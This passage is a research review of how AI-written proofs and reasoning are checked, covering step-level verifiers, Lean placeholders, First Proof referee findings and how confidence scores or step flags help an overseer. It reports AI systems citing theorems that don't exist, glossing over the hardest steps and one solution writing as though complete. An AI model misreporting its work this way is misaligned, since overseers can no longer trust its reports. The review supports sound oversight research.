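The checker trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, and it used the least data. But it was slightly worse at picking right answers than two of the others, and none of the four did as well as a plain majority vote, which scored 66.2%. A developer who compared only the scores for picking right answers would have chosen the checker trained on labels from continuations.

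The two columns conflict because the second test rewards any right answer, even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. A good step checker gives a low score to a solution with a right answer and a false step, and loses a point if it picks a solution with a wrong answer instead. Developers who tune their checkers on this test therefore push them towards judging outcomes. In four public process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Such a checker scores every step but works much like an outcome reward model. An overseer who looked at the lowest-scoring step would often find the answer line.

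To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the labels from the continuations and from the judging model put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, but a checker trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on the full set with the judging model's labels. The team then used this method on a larger scale to train a 72-billion-parameter checker. On 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but wrong steps, it found the error in 64.5%, compared with 14.7% for an earlier checker trained on Math-Shepherd and 28.2% for one trained on human labels.

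The new checker scored 78.3 overall on *ProcessBench*. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that the researchers prompted to criticise the solution, scored 87.9. These figures date from January 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Researchers still cite the test as evidence of the limits of trained step checkers. *BioPRM* (2026), which extends step checking to laboratory protocols in biology, is one example. Trained checkers have also become more like prompted critics. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), some newer process reward models write out their reasons before they label a step, so an overseer can check the reasons as well as the number.

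### Right answers from wrong derivations

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended the problem beyond maths to physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. In one of its examples, a model asked for the area of a circle with a radius of 2 uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π, which also happens to be the area. Experts examined responses to 2,500 university-level questions and found that 17% had a right answer but a flawed derivation.

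The test contains 2,530 responses, and a checker must decide whether both the answer and the derivation are correct. The best checkers were general reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 88.6% of the responses correctly, and GPT-5 judged 88.1% correctly. CompassVerifier-32B, a model built to compare answers with a key, judged the answer correctly 88.7% of the time but the solution as a whole only 73.3% of the time.

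CompassVerifier caught only 4.7% of the responses that had right answers but flawed derivations. The best of the eight checkers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, caught 45.9%. That figure probably understates its ability, because Wang and colleagues had used the same model to select the responses. They ran it eight times on each one and kept only those on which its verdicts were mixed, which removed every flawed derivation it caught all eight times.

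*PRIME* scores checkers on a single verdict for each derivation, so a good score doesn't show that a checker can locate the flaw. A checker that compares only answers will miss most of these flawed derivations. Adding a check of the derivation to the training reward also raised the trained models' scores on most tests.

### Checking research proofs one step at a time

Yifeng Sun's *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026) tested step checking on proofs from the First Proof challenge. An AI agent split each proof into small steps, all initially "open". It then tried to write out each step in more detail, listing what the step used from earlier in the proof and from outside it.

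The agent marks a step "verified" only if the longer version is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source. It marks a step "flawed" only if it can point to a specific error, such as a false statement or a theorem whose conditions don't hold. It then rechecks that error and returns the step to "open" if the complaint was only about wording or a standard convention. It can also split a step that turns out to be too large.

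The agent accepts a proof when every step is verified. It rejects a proof when it confirms a flaw, or after five rounds in a row without progress. The labels show whether a rejected proof contains a known error or only a step that the agent couldn't complete. Aletheia's "no output" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The test set had 11 valid proofs, from Aletheia and OpenAI, and 10 invalid ones. Eight of the invalid proofs came from language models that the organisers of First Proof had tried themselves, and the other two were Aletheia's version A proof of problem 7 and OpenAI's proof of problem 2. A method got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

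| Method | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Share of passed proofs that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 78% |
| Whole proof, Codex 5.4 with strict instructions | 7.3 | 8 | 79% |
| One sentence at a time, Codex 5.4 | 9 | 9 | 90% |
| Step-checking agent | 8 | 10 | 100% |

Whole-proof checking caught about eight of the ten invalid proofs, and the agent caught all of them. All three simpler methods accepted Aletheia's flawed proof of problem 7, which Aletheia's own verifier had approved. According to Sun, they missed the flaw because they did not strictly check outside theorems.

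But the evidence for the full method is thin. A checker that catches 80% of invalid proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 11% of the time. Reading one sentence at a time, without the three states or the record of sources, also gave 18 correct verdicts, so much of the benefit may come from reading in small pieces. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" in the whole text. Sun suspects that Gemini may have learned about these proofs from public discussions, but a good prompt might still be able to replace the whole procedure.

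The agent did not pass three valid proofs: Aletheia's version B proof of problem 7 and both of its proofs of problem 10. On problem 10, it flagged the possibility that a certain kind of matrix has zeros on its diagonal, which would make a later division impossible. Experts in the field assume these matrices have no such zeros. The objection was too strict, but an expert could have settled it in a minute because it concerned one specific assumption. With only a low score for the whole proof, the expert would have had to recheck it from the beginning.

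### Making hidden premises visible

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, apply a similar idea to questions with short answers. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution as a series of states, each a list of what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a citation, a computation or a fact given in the question to justify it. Judging models then check whether the justification covers the whole change. If a problem remains after a limited number of repairs, the system does not certify the answer.

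The format is meant to expose unstated premises. Suppose the divisor solution skipped step 3 and went straight from 4094 = 2 × 2047 to "4094 is the product of two different primes". A reader could easily overlook the missing claim that 2047 is prime. In Theoria, that claim has to appear in the list with its own justification, and a judge that redoes the calculation can find that 2047 is 23 × 89.

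Saldivar and Slivinski tested the system on 185 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. The solver, which could search the web, got 155 right.

| Theoria's verdict | Answers | Solver right | Solver wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 105 | 97 (92.4%) | 8 |
| Declined | 80 | 58 (72.5%) | 22 |

The system withheld 22 of the 30 wrong answers, but also 58 right ones. Under the earlier rule for abstaining, withholding these 80 answers is worthwhile only if L, the loss from a wrong answer relative to the gain from a right one, is above 58/22, or about 2.6.

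For choosing which answers to release, a single final confidence score from a separate judge worked as well as checking every step, and it is much simpler. The researchers had two strong models, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex, separately score each answer, and kept the 105 answers that each model scored highest. Of those 105, 97 were right with Claude Opus as the judge and 98 with Codex.

But the two methods made different mistakes. Between them, Theoria and Claude Opus approved 14 wrong answers, but both approved only two of these. Of the 77 answers that both approved, 74 (96%) were right. An overseer who can run both checks therefore gains more from combining them than from replacing one with the other, though fewer answers will be released.

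The clearest gain from step checking came in a separate test. Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 proofs in 15 subjects, each with one deliberate mistake, and had GPT-5.5 check them both ways.

| Planted error | Caught step by step | Caught in the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
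| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

Nine of the eleven extra catches were hidden premises. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this pattern from the design, because a wrong number is visible in any format, while a missing premise is easy to overlook in ordinary prose. The result for misapplied theorems is harder to reconcile with Aletheia's proof of problem 7, where the whole-proof checkers missed a theorem's unstated conditions. Misapplied theorems and hidden premises can overlap, though, and planted errors may be easier to find than errors a model makes on its own.

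When Theoria declines to certify an answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. On 65 graduate-level science questions, it certified 34 answers, and 33 of them were right, but so were 26 of the 31 it declined. It certified all seven answers in general physics but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry, where multi-step synthesis is hard to write as a series of justified changes. Theoria therefore declines some answers more because of the form of the argument than because the conclusion is doubtful.

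Step checking is also weak at catching a misread question. If a solution takes "at most" to mean "at least", every later step can still follow correctly. Theoria has a separate judge compare the first state with the question, but Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that subtle misreadings can slip through. Aletheia gave valid arguments for misread Erdős problems, and a checker that examined only the inferences could have approved every step.

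## How do mathematicians mark and check doubtful steps in proofs?

Mathematicians were checking long arguments centuries before software could, and they don't check every step. A referee, the expert a journal asks to assess a paper, works through some steps, trusts others and sends a few back to the author. Referees read AI-written proofs in the same selective way.

### Which steps do experts check?

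For *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and then interviewed them. When they doubted a step, they sometimes proved it rigorously, sometimes settled for an informal argument, and sometimes only tried the claim on examples. Examples can mislead, and anyone who tested the rule behind step 3 of the divisor problem on the exponents 2, 3, 5 and 7 would have wrongly accepted it. The mathematicians' checks also depended on the branch of mathematics and on whether a student or a colleague had written the argument. A step that a colleague asserts without proof is usually routine, but a student may have misunderstood it.

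Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 beginning undergraduates in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012). The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth more often between consecutive lines, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for the unstated reason that leads from one line to the next. The experts thus focused on the links between statements, which are what a step-level flag describes. Even so, they disagreed about whether some of the short proofs were valid.

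Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock followed this up in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013). They showed 109 research mathematicians one short argument from undergraduate calculus, which derives the integral of 1/x. In essence, it starts from the rule

∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (k + 1),

which holds for every k except −1. As k approaches −1, the right-hand side approaches ln x, so the argument concludes that the integral of 1/t from 1 to x is ln x.

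About a quarter of the mathematicians judged the argument valid, and the rest judged it invalid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection from other mathematicians, most still judged it valid.

The argument's obvious weak point is its assumption that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which isn't true in general. It is true here, because tᵏ approaches 1/t uniformly between 1 and x, and a reader who knows the relevant theorem can add the missing line. So the dispute is about how much the author should have written down. One expert's yes-or-no verdict depends on that expert's standards as well as the quality of the proof.

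Referees of full-length papers check less than outsiders tend to assume. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of proof checking by a psychiatrist, gathers the evidence. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Interviews with editors of leading journals showed that they ask about importance first. The check for correctness comes later, takes a long time and does not guarantee that a paper is correct.

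Mathematicians also check a proof less closely when they trust its author. Vladimir Voevodsky, a prominent mathematician, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. As Fukui retells it, the error had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. This saves time when the author is usually right, but it means the hardest steps get the least scrutiny.

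### When is a gap acceptable?

A gap is a place where the written argument doesn't establish the next claim, and every readable proof has some. Step 5 of the divisor solution states without proof that a product of two different primes has exactly four divisors. No mathematician would object, since any reader can supply the proof. Step 3 looks much the same on the page, but the claim it states without proof, that 2047 is prime, is false and so can't be proved.

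The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes treats deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it (summarised in Proofs and Prompts, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, 2026). On this view, a gap is acceptable if the skeptic could ask "why?" and get an answer at once, so which gaps are acceptable depends on who the skeptic is. For instance, experts in the field of First Proof's problem 7 assume by convention that the semisimple Lie groups they study are linear, although some are not. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, an automated step checker without guidance can easily wrongly flag this convention as a flaw.

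The organisers of First Proof gave referees a test for the second round of the challenge, in June 2026. A referee who found an error or gap had to imagine a mathematician with the right background repairing it. The proof needed only minor revisions if the referee would be confident enough in that repair to accept it without reading it, and major revisions if they would want to see it.

This test judges a gap by how much work is needed to fill it, so a missing argument at the most important step can still be minor if every expert knows how to supply it. It also suggests that a flag is more useful if it indicates how much work may remain as well as where the gap is. For example, a writer could follow "I have not proved this" with "the usual compactness argument should work" or "I do not know how to prove this."

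### Verdicts on whole proofs and objections to single steps

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The written argument was about 250 pages long and relied on three gigabytes of computer calculations. According to Fukui, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on the proof and were "99% certain" that it was right, but they could not check every calculation.

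The 99% was a final confidence score, and Hales could not use it to find a step to repair. The remark about the computations was more useful, but it covered most of what made the proof hard to check. In 2003, with the review stalled, Hales started a project to verify the entire proof with software. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with the referees' caveat. The software project removed the remaining doubt when it finished in August 2014, eleven years after it began.

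Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but questions from one of the referees, Nick Katz, exposed a gap. The gap was in a particular part of the argument, so Wiles had a definite problem to work on. He and Richard Taylor solved it about a year later, and the proof was published in May 1995.

Finding the doubtful step doesn't always settle whether a proof is correct. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a problem about the prime factors of three numbers a, b and a + b. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that the argument fails at Corollary 3.12 and that no small change could repair it. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the work. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021. He is the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. Most mathematicians still don't accept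 the proof.

The objection narrowed a dispute over four long papers to a single inference, so a newcomer knows which argument to ask for. But it can't end the dispute while the two sides read that inference differently. The journal's favourable verdict on the whole proof did even less to persuade people, because it didn't address the objection.

Fukui describes receiving both kinds of criticism for a single paper, which claimed to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for an error, saying that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one, and suggested writing the argument in Lean, a proof-checking program. The reviewer was right that the proof contained an error but could not have said what it was.

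Translating the proof into Lean forced Fukui to write out a claim that the manuscript had left out. The manuscript showed that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but the argument needed the stronger claim that they never take a square value. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, a square. Anyone who wants to repair the proof can now start from the missing claim instead of reading sixty pages.

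Sometimes the author raises the doubt. In December 2020 Scholze asked Lean users to check a central theorem of condensed mathematics, a new framework he was helping to develop, because he didn't fully trust his own reasoning. They finished in July 2022. Because he had singled out one theorem where an error would do great damage, they knew which part of a large theory to work on first. This is the closest parallel in mathematics to a model flagging its own weak step, and it worked because Scholze was able to identify the step and willing to admit his doubt in public.

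### A placeholder for an unproved step

A formal proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, is one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Nobody writes a long formal proof in order from the first line to the last, so Lean lets an author put the word "sorry" where a proof should be. The divisor solution's third step could look like this:

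```
theorem step3 : Nat.Prime 2047 := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this, even though the statement is false, and prints a warning that the theorem uses "sorry". The author can then build on step 3 as if it were proved.

The mark also carries over to later results. On request, Lean lists every assumption behind a theorem, and the list includes a special entry if the theorem relies on any step with a placeholder. In the divisor solution, the lists for steps 4 and 6 would include that entry because those steps depend on step 3, but the list for step 5 would not. Lean can make this distinction because it records which results each proof uses.

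A written hedge appears only if the author notices a doubt and chooses to mention it. In Lean, an author can't skip a proof by accident, because a step without one produces an error unless it has a placeholder. However, the placeholder marks the step as unproved without showing how doubtful it is. An author can use the same placeholder for a trivial fact they will prove later and for a statement that nobody knows how to prove.

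*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these placeholders to organise a team of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean. One agent writes a skeleton of the paper in which every result has a formal statement and every proof is a placeholder, often with a list of the earlier results it should use. Other agents pick placeholders whose listed results already have proofs, and work on them in parallel. If an agent can't prove its step, it can report why, and another agent may split the step or correct the statement. An automatic check must approve every change, so no agent judges its own work.

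They tested the system on two 2026 papers about four of Erdős's problems. It proved all seven target theorems without leaving any placeholders. Including the supporting results, it proved 258 lemmas and theorems. A commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours.

When a translation is unfinished, the position of the placeholders matters more than their number. If a long paper has only two left, but they stand in for its deepest results, the part that made it worth publishing is still unproved.

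### What a complete check leaves open

When no placeholders remain, the kernel has confirmed that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but the statement may still not mean what the author or reader thinks it means. LeanMarathon describes a mistranslated theorem as the most wasteful kind of failure, since every proof built towards it is useless. Before any proving starts, a separate agent compares the original theorem with its formal version, including the assumptions and definitions.

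The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much care a statement can need. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he wrote with Claude, as seventeen million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Within about a day, many people had rebuilt it on their own machines, several independently written checkers had accepted it, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its library had certified both the statement and the proof.

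They could certify the statement so quickly because Alpöge had used one that experts had already written and examined for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. According to Fukui, an early version had a weak point at the number 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean has to assign one. The hypothesis says that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. If the arbitrary value at 1 had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real problem. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the number 1.

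Most theorems don't have a statement that experts vetted in advance. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that no one had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems.

A month later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard discussed the release again in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which recommends several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since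 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily have missed the difference.

An unproved claim can also be a hypothesis of the theorem itself. Fukui's final Lean file proves that no magic square of squares exists if the missing claim is true. Lean gives no warning about this theorem, because theorems are allowed to have hypotheses. Readers can see the assumption in the theorem's statement, but a search for placeholders won't find it.

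Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, and using several independent checkers guards against that. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts. He believes results verified in Lean, but he regards this as an appeal to authority because the reader hasn't personally been convinced. That is a loss for people who want to understand the theorem, but it matters less to an overseer who only needs to know whether to rely on it, provided somebody has read the statement.

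### How referees graded AI-written proofs

Most AI systems still write their proofs in ordinary prose, where a missing step triggers no warning. The second round of First Proof gives the most detailed public record of what experts find in such proofs. In that round, unlike the first, the organisers ran the systems themselves and had experts grade the answers.

Ten mathematicians or small teams each supplied a problem they had solved but not published, with a proof of at most eight pages. Four systems had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times and have them check and improve each other's work. Because of a technical fault, one harness had no answer to problem 6, which left 39 solutions.

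Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 to grade the systems' solutions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. The referees had four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. They were told to give the most weight to correctness, and a correct, comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written. An editorial board then used the referees' reports to decide on one verdict per solution. The table counts the verdicts published in *First Proof Second Batch*.

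| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution received a passing grade, meaning one of the top two grades. But only 17 of the 39 solutions passed, so more than half had a serious flaw. Momus's results may understate its ability, because its developers reported a timing fault that corrupted some of its work.

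The referees repeatedly noticed that the AI systems wrote out routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a crucial claim to "standard arguments", and others to papers that didn't contain it. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, described this unusual "texture" to Moskowitz in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. The organisers didn't measure how often this happened, but their summaries contain several clear cases.

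On problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote clearly and at length about the easy material, but gave the most important step one vague paragraph, citing well-known works that had no bearing on the claim. On problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, it called one property the "key point" and then justified it with a miscited theorem. The theorem guarantees the property only almost everywhere, but the proof needed it everywhere. The referees said a non-expert would have had trouble finding this mistake. On problem 4, it quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and deduced the result in a few lines, but the earlier paper it cited, by the problem's author, contains no such theorem.

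This pattern undermines the way experts decide what to read closely. When a competent author calls a step standard, it usually is, and a long passage usually covers something difficult. A referee who read these AI proofs with the same expectations would spend hours on paragraphs that were never in doubt and might skip the sentence that needed checking. That may be partly why another organiser, Mohammed Abouzaid, counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the main findings.

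The vagueness may still help a referee find the gap in a proof. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ProofCouncil team, looked into the three problems that no system solved. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that Schmitt thought the systems in some cases lacked one unexpected idea that the human solution used to close the last gap. If so, the point where an AI proof suddenly becomes brief is a good place to start checking. If the system flagged its doubt at that step, the referee would not have to search for it.

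At least five of the 19 rejected solutions acknowledged that they were incomplete, although one of them went on to write as if it had finished. On problem 4, for example, ProofCouncil made real progress, reduced the rest to a complicated inequality and stated clearly that it had not established the main result. None of the five came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, whose prompt, supplied by OpenAI, told it not to return until it had a complete proof. That instruction left little room for admitting a gap, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had only four rejected solutions, too few to show that the prompt was the cause.

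The grades don't reflect this difference. ProofCouncil's honest partial solution to problem 4 and ChatGPT's invented theorem both received "reject". That is fair if the referee is deciding whether the problem is solved, but a mathematician who wanted to continue the work could build on ProofCouncil's solution and would be misled by ChatGPT's.

Newer systems did much better in the third round, in October 2026, when ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven (First Proof, 2026). The two rounds aren't directly comparable because both the problems and the scoring changed (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and a wrong answer could score below zero, which was worse than submitting nothing. Anthropic's harness, Siege, withheld five of its ten answers and got three right (*Continual Graph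 Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026).

Citations remained a weakness. The referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Unlike a missing credit, a citation that doesn't support its claim harms the logic of a proof, because it leaves a gap where the reader thinks someone else has already proved the step.

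### Agreement on the step, disagreement on the verdict

In the first round of First Proof, Google DeepMind's Aletheia returned answers to only six problems, including problem 8. Three outside specialists judged the problem 8 proof from Aletheia's version B correct before the deadline. A mathematician inside Google had reservations, so the team widened the panel to four specialists and three mathematicians from neighbouring fields. Five of the seven rated the proof correct, while one specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring field considered it incomplete.

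Feng and colleagues compared the assessments and found that the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics. None had found an error, and most thought that two parts of the proof were vague or sketchy. One doubter thought the weakest point was the step that extends the smoothing of a surface from near its corners along its edges. The panel disagreed about how to apply the standard "publishable after minor revisions". Some considered adding detail at that step a minor revision, while others considered the proof unfinished without it.

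A reader who saw only "5 of 7" might take it as a 71% chance that the proof is right, which none of the experts had said. The comment on the smoothing step is more useful because it describes what all the experts could see in the text and lets readers apply their own standard. Someone who needs the result for their own work can ask for the missing detail, while someone who wants to know whether the approach is promising can continue without it.

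The referees in the second round had a more precise test for minor revisions, but they had similar trouble choosing between major revisions and rejection. ProofCouncil's solution to that round's problem 8, which is unrelated to the earlier problem 8, relied on a "fact" that it said was in the literature. One of its citations proved only a special case and another was irrelevant. The referees agreed that the claim was probably true, that no published proof existed and that proving it would take substantial work. They still debated which grade the solution deserved, and the editors finally rejected it.

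## Which form of stated doubt helps an overseer more?

The First Proof referees found that knowing where a solution is doubtful doesn't settle whether to accept it. An overseer with many solutions has to decide which ones to read, where to look in each, whether to accept it, and how to repair it if it is wrong. A final confidence score is most useful for deciding what to read and what to accept, while a step-level flag is most useful for finding and repairing an error.

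### The overseer's four decisions

The overseer needs a ranking to choose which solutions to open, and scores provide one directly. Counting flags is a poor substitute, because a long, sound solution may have more flags than a short, wrong one.

Once an overseer starts reading a solution, only doubt flagged at a specific step shows them where to begin checking, because two chains with the same overall confidence score can have very different weak points.

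The overseer needs a probability to apply a threshold for accepting solutions. Flags don't supply one, but checking a flagged step can change the probability a great deal. In the divisor problem, a reader who factors 2047 knows to reject the answer, whatever score the model gave it.

Stated doubt needs the most detail when it is used to repair the reasoning. A score doesn't show an author what to fix, and a flag without a reason shows only where the problem may be. A flag with a reason also suggests what to do next.

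### What an overseer can find in 400 steps

Suppose an overseer receives 100 solutions of 20 steps each. Eighty are right, and the other 20 each contain one wrong step. The overseer has time to read 400 of the 2,000 steps and recognises every wrong step they read. If the solutions state no doubt, the overseer reads 20 of them at random and can expect to find four of the 20 errors.

Now suppose the model gives a low score to 70% of the wrong solutions and 20% of the right ones. (This corresponds to an AUC-ROC of 0.75, about what Pandey and colleagues found for stated confidence.) Then 30 solutions get low scores, and 14 of them are wrong. The overseer has time to read 20 of the 30 and can expect to find 9.3 wrong solutions.

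Suppose instead that the model flags 70% of the wrong steps and 5% of the 1,980 sound ones. That makes 14 true flags and 99 false ones. To check a flag, the reader has to read the flagged step and the two before it. Checking all 113 flags therefore takes as long as reading 339 steps and reveals 14 errors. Reading other steps in the remaining time reveals another 0.2 errors on average.

An overseer who has both a score for each solution and flags on individual steps can start with the flagged steps in the low-scoring solutions. The table shows the expected number of errors found at different false-alarm rates (the share of sound steps that the model flags). The table assumes that mistakes in the scores are independent of mistakes in the flags.

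| False-alarm rate of flags | No stated doubt | Scores only | Flags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 9.3 | 14.2 | 14.5 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 9.3 |

Flags help an overseer far more than scores at a 5% false-alarm rate but slightly less at 10%, when there are 212 flags and time to check only 133. At 30%, an overseer who has only flags would do better to read solutions at random, and one who also has scores would do better to read the low-scoring solutions in full.

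In general, a flag is worth checking if

(share of flags that are right) / (steps it takes to check one) > errors per step in other reading.

An overseer who reads steps at random finds 0.01 errors per step, so these flags must be right more than 3% of the time to do better. They are, as long as the false-alarm rate stays below 23%. An overseer who reads low-scoring solutions finds 0.023 errors per step. To beat that, the flags must be right more than 7% of the time, which requires a false-alarm rate below 9%. If the overseer uses flags only to choose where to look within low-scoring solutions, the false-alarm rate can be as high as 22%, because errors are more common there and more of the flags are right.

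These limits also depend on how long a check takes. If each flag came with a reason that let the reader check it in the time a single step takes, flags alone would do as well as scores up to a false-alarm rate of 30%. Explaining a flag can therefore help as much as making it more accurate.

Scores help more when the overseer has to accept solutions without reading them. Of the 70 high-scoring solutions, six (9%) are wrong. If the overseer instead accepted only solutions without flags, about 31 would qualify, and 7% of those would be wrong. So few would qualify because even at a 5% false-alarm rate per step, a sound 20-step solution has a 64% chance of getting at least one flag. Scores therefore let the overseer accept more than twice as many solutions at a similar error rate.

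In the example, a flag only marks a place to look. Flags may also lead real readers to trust a solution more or check it less.

### How people respond to hedged answers

A hedge at the start of an answer expresses doubt about the whole answer in words instead of a number. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested the effect of such hedges on 404 people who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right exactly half the time. For two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

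| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the personal hedges had a statistically significant effect. They brought people's accuracy back to roughly that of people who had no AI, and they made people less willing to use the system.

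The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the AI was wrong half the time and people trusted it too much. In the group with personal hedges, a hedge reduced readers' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. At those rates, random hedging helps readers only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time, or about 57% for impersonal hedges. These figures are rough and come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a reliable model would make its readers less accurate by hedging at random, and that its hedges must fall mostly on its errors to help them.

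A general warning can sometimes do as well as a specific one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a permanent disclaimer with highlights on the words the model was least sure of. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated quantities from images. The disclaimer was the most effective at improving reliance on the logic questions, and it didn't take people significantly longer. The highlights reduced excessive reliance but took more time. People also tended to gain more confidence when they had wrongly trusted or wrongly dismissed the AI, so asking readers whether a display helped them is a poor way to test it.

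### Which parts to mark

Highlighting has been more useful when it marks what a reader will need to change. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with faulty code from an AI model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the words the model had been least likely to generate, and one with highlights on the words that programmers were most likely to edit. To choose this last set, the researchers had six other programmers correct the same code and highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed.

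| Highlighted words | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38.3% |
| Least likely to be generated | 9.58 minutes | 30.0% |
| Most likely to need editing | 8.61 minutes | 50.0% |

Participants worked significantly faster with highlights based on edits than with those based on the model's probabilities. The differences in tests passed weren't statistically significant, although the order was the same in all three tasks. A ten-minute limit per task cut many attempts short, which makes both columns harder to interpret.

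The two kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text, so the difference came from where they were placed. A model has many reasonable choices when it names a variable or starts a new line, so each choice has a low probability even when the code is correct. Participants complained that the probability highlights often marked correct code, and one ignored them completely. Probabilities make poor flags for the same reason they make poor step scores. The edit-based highlights were close to a best case, because the researchers had already seen people correct the same code. A developer working on new problems would have to predict the edits.

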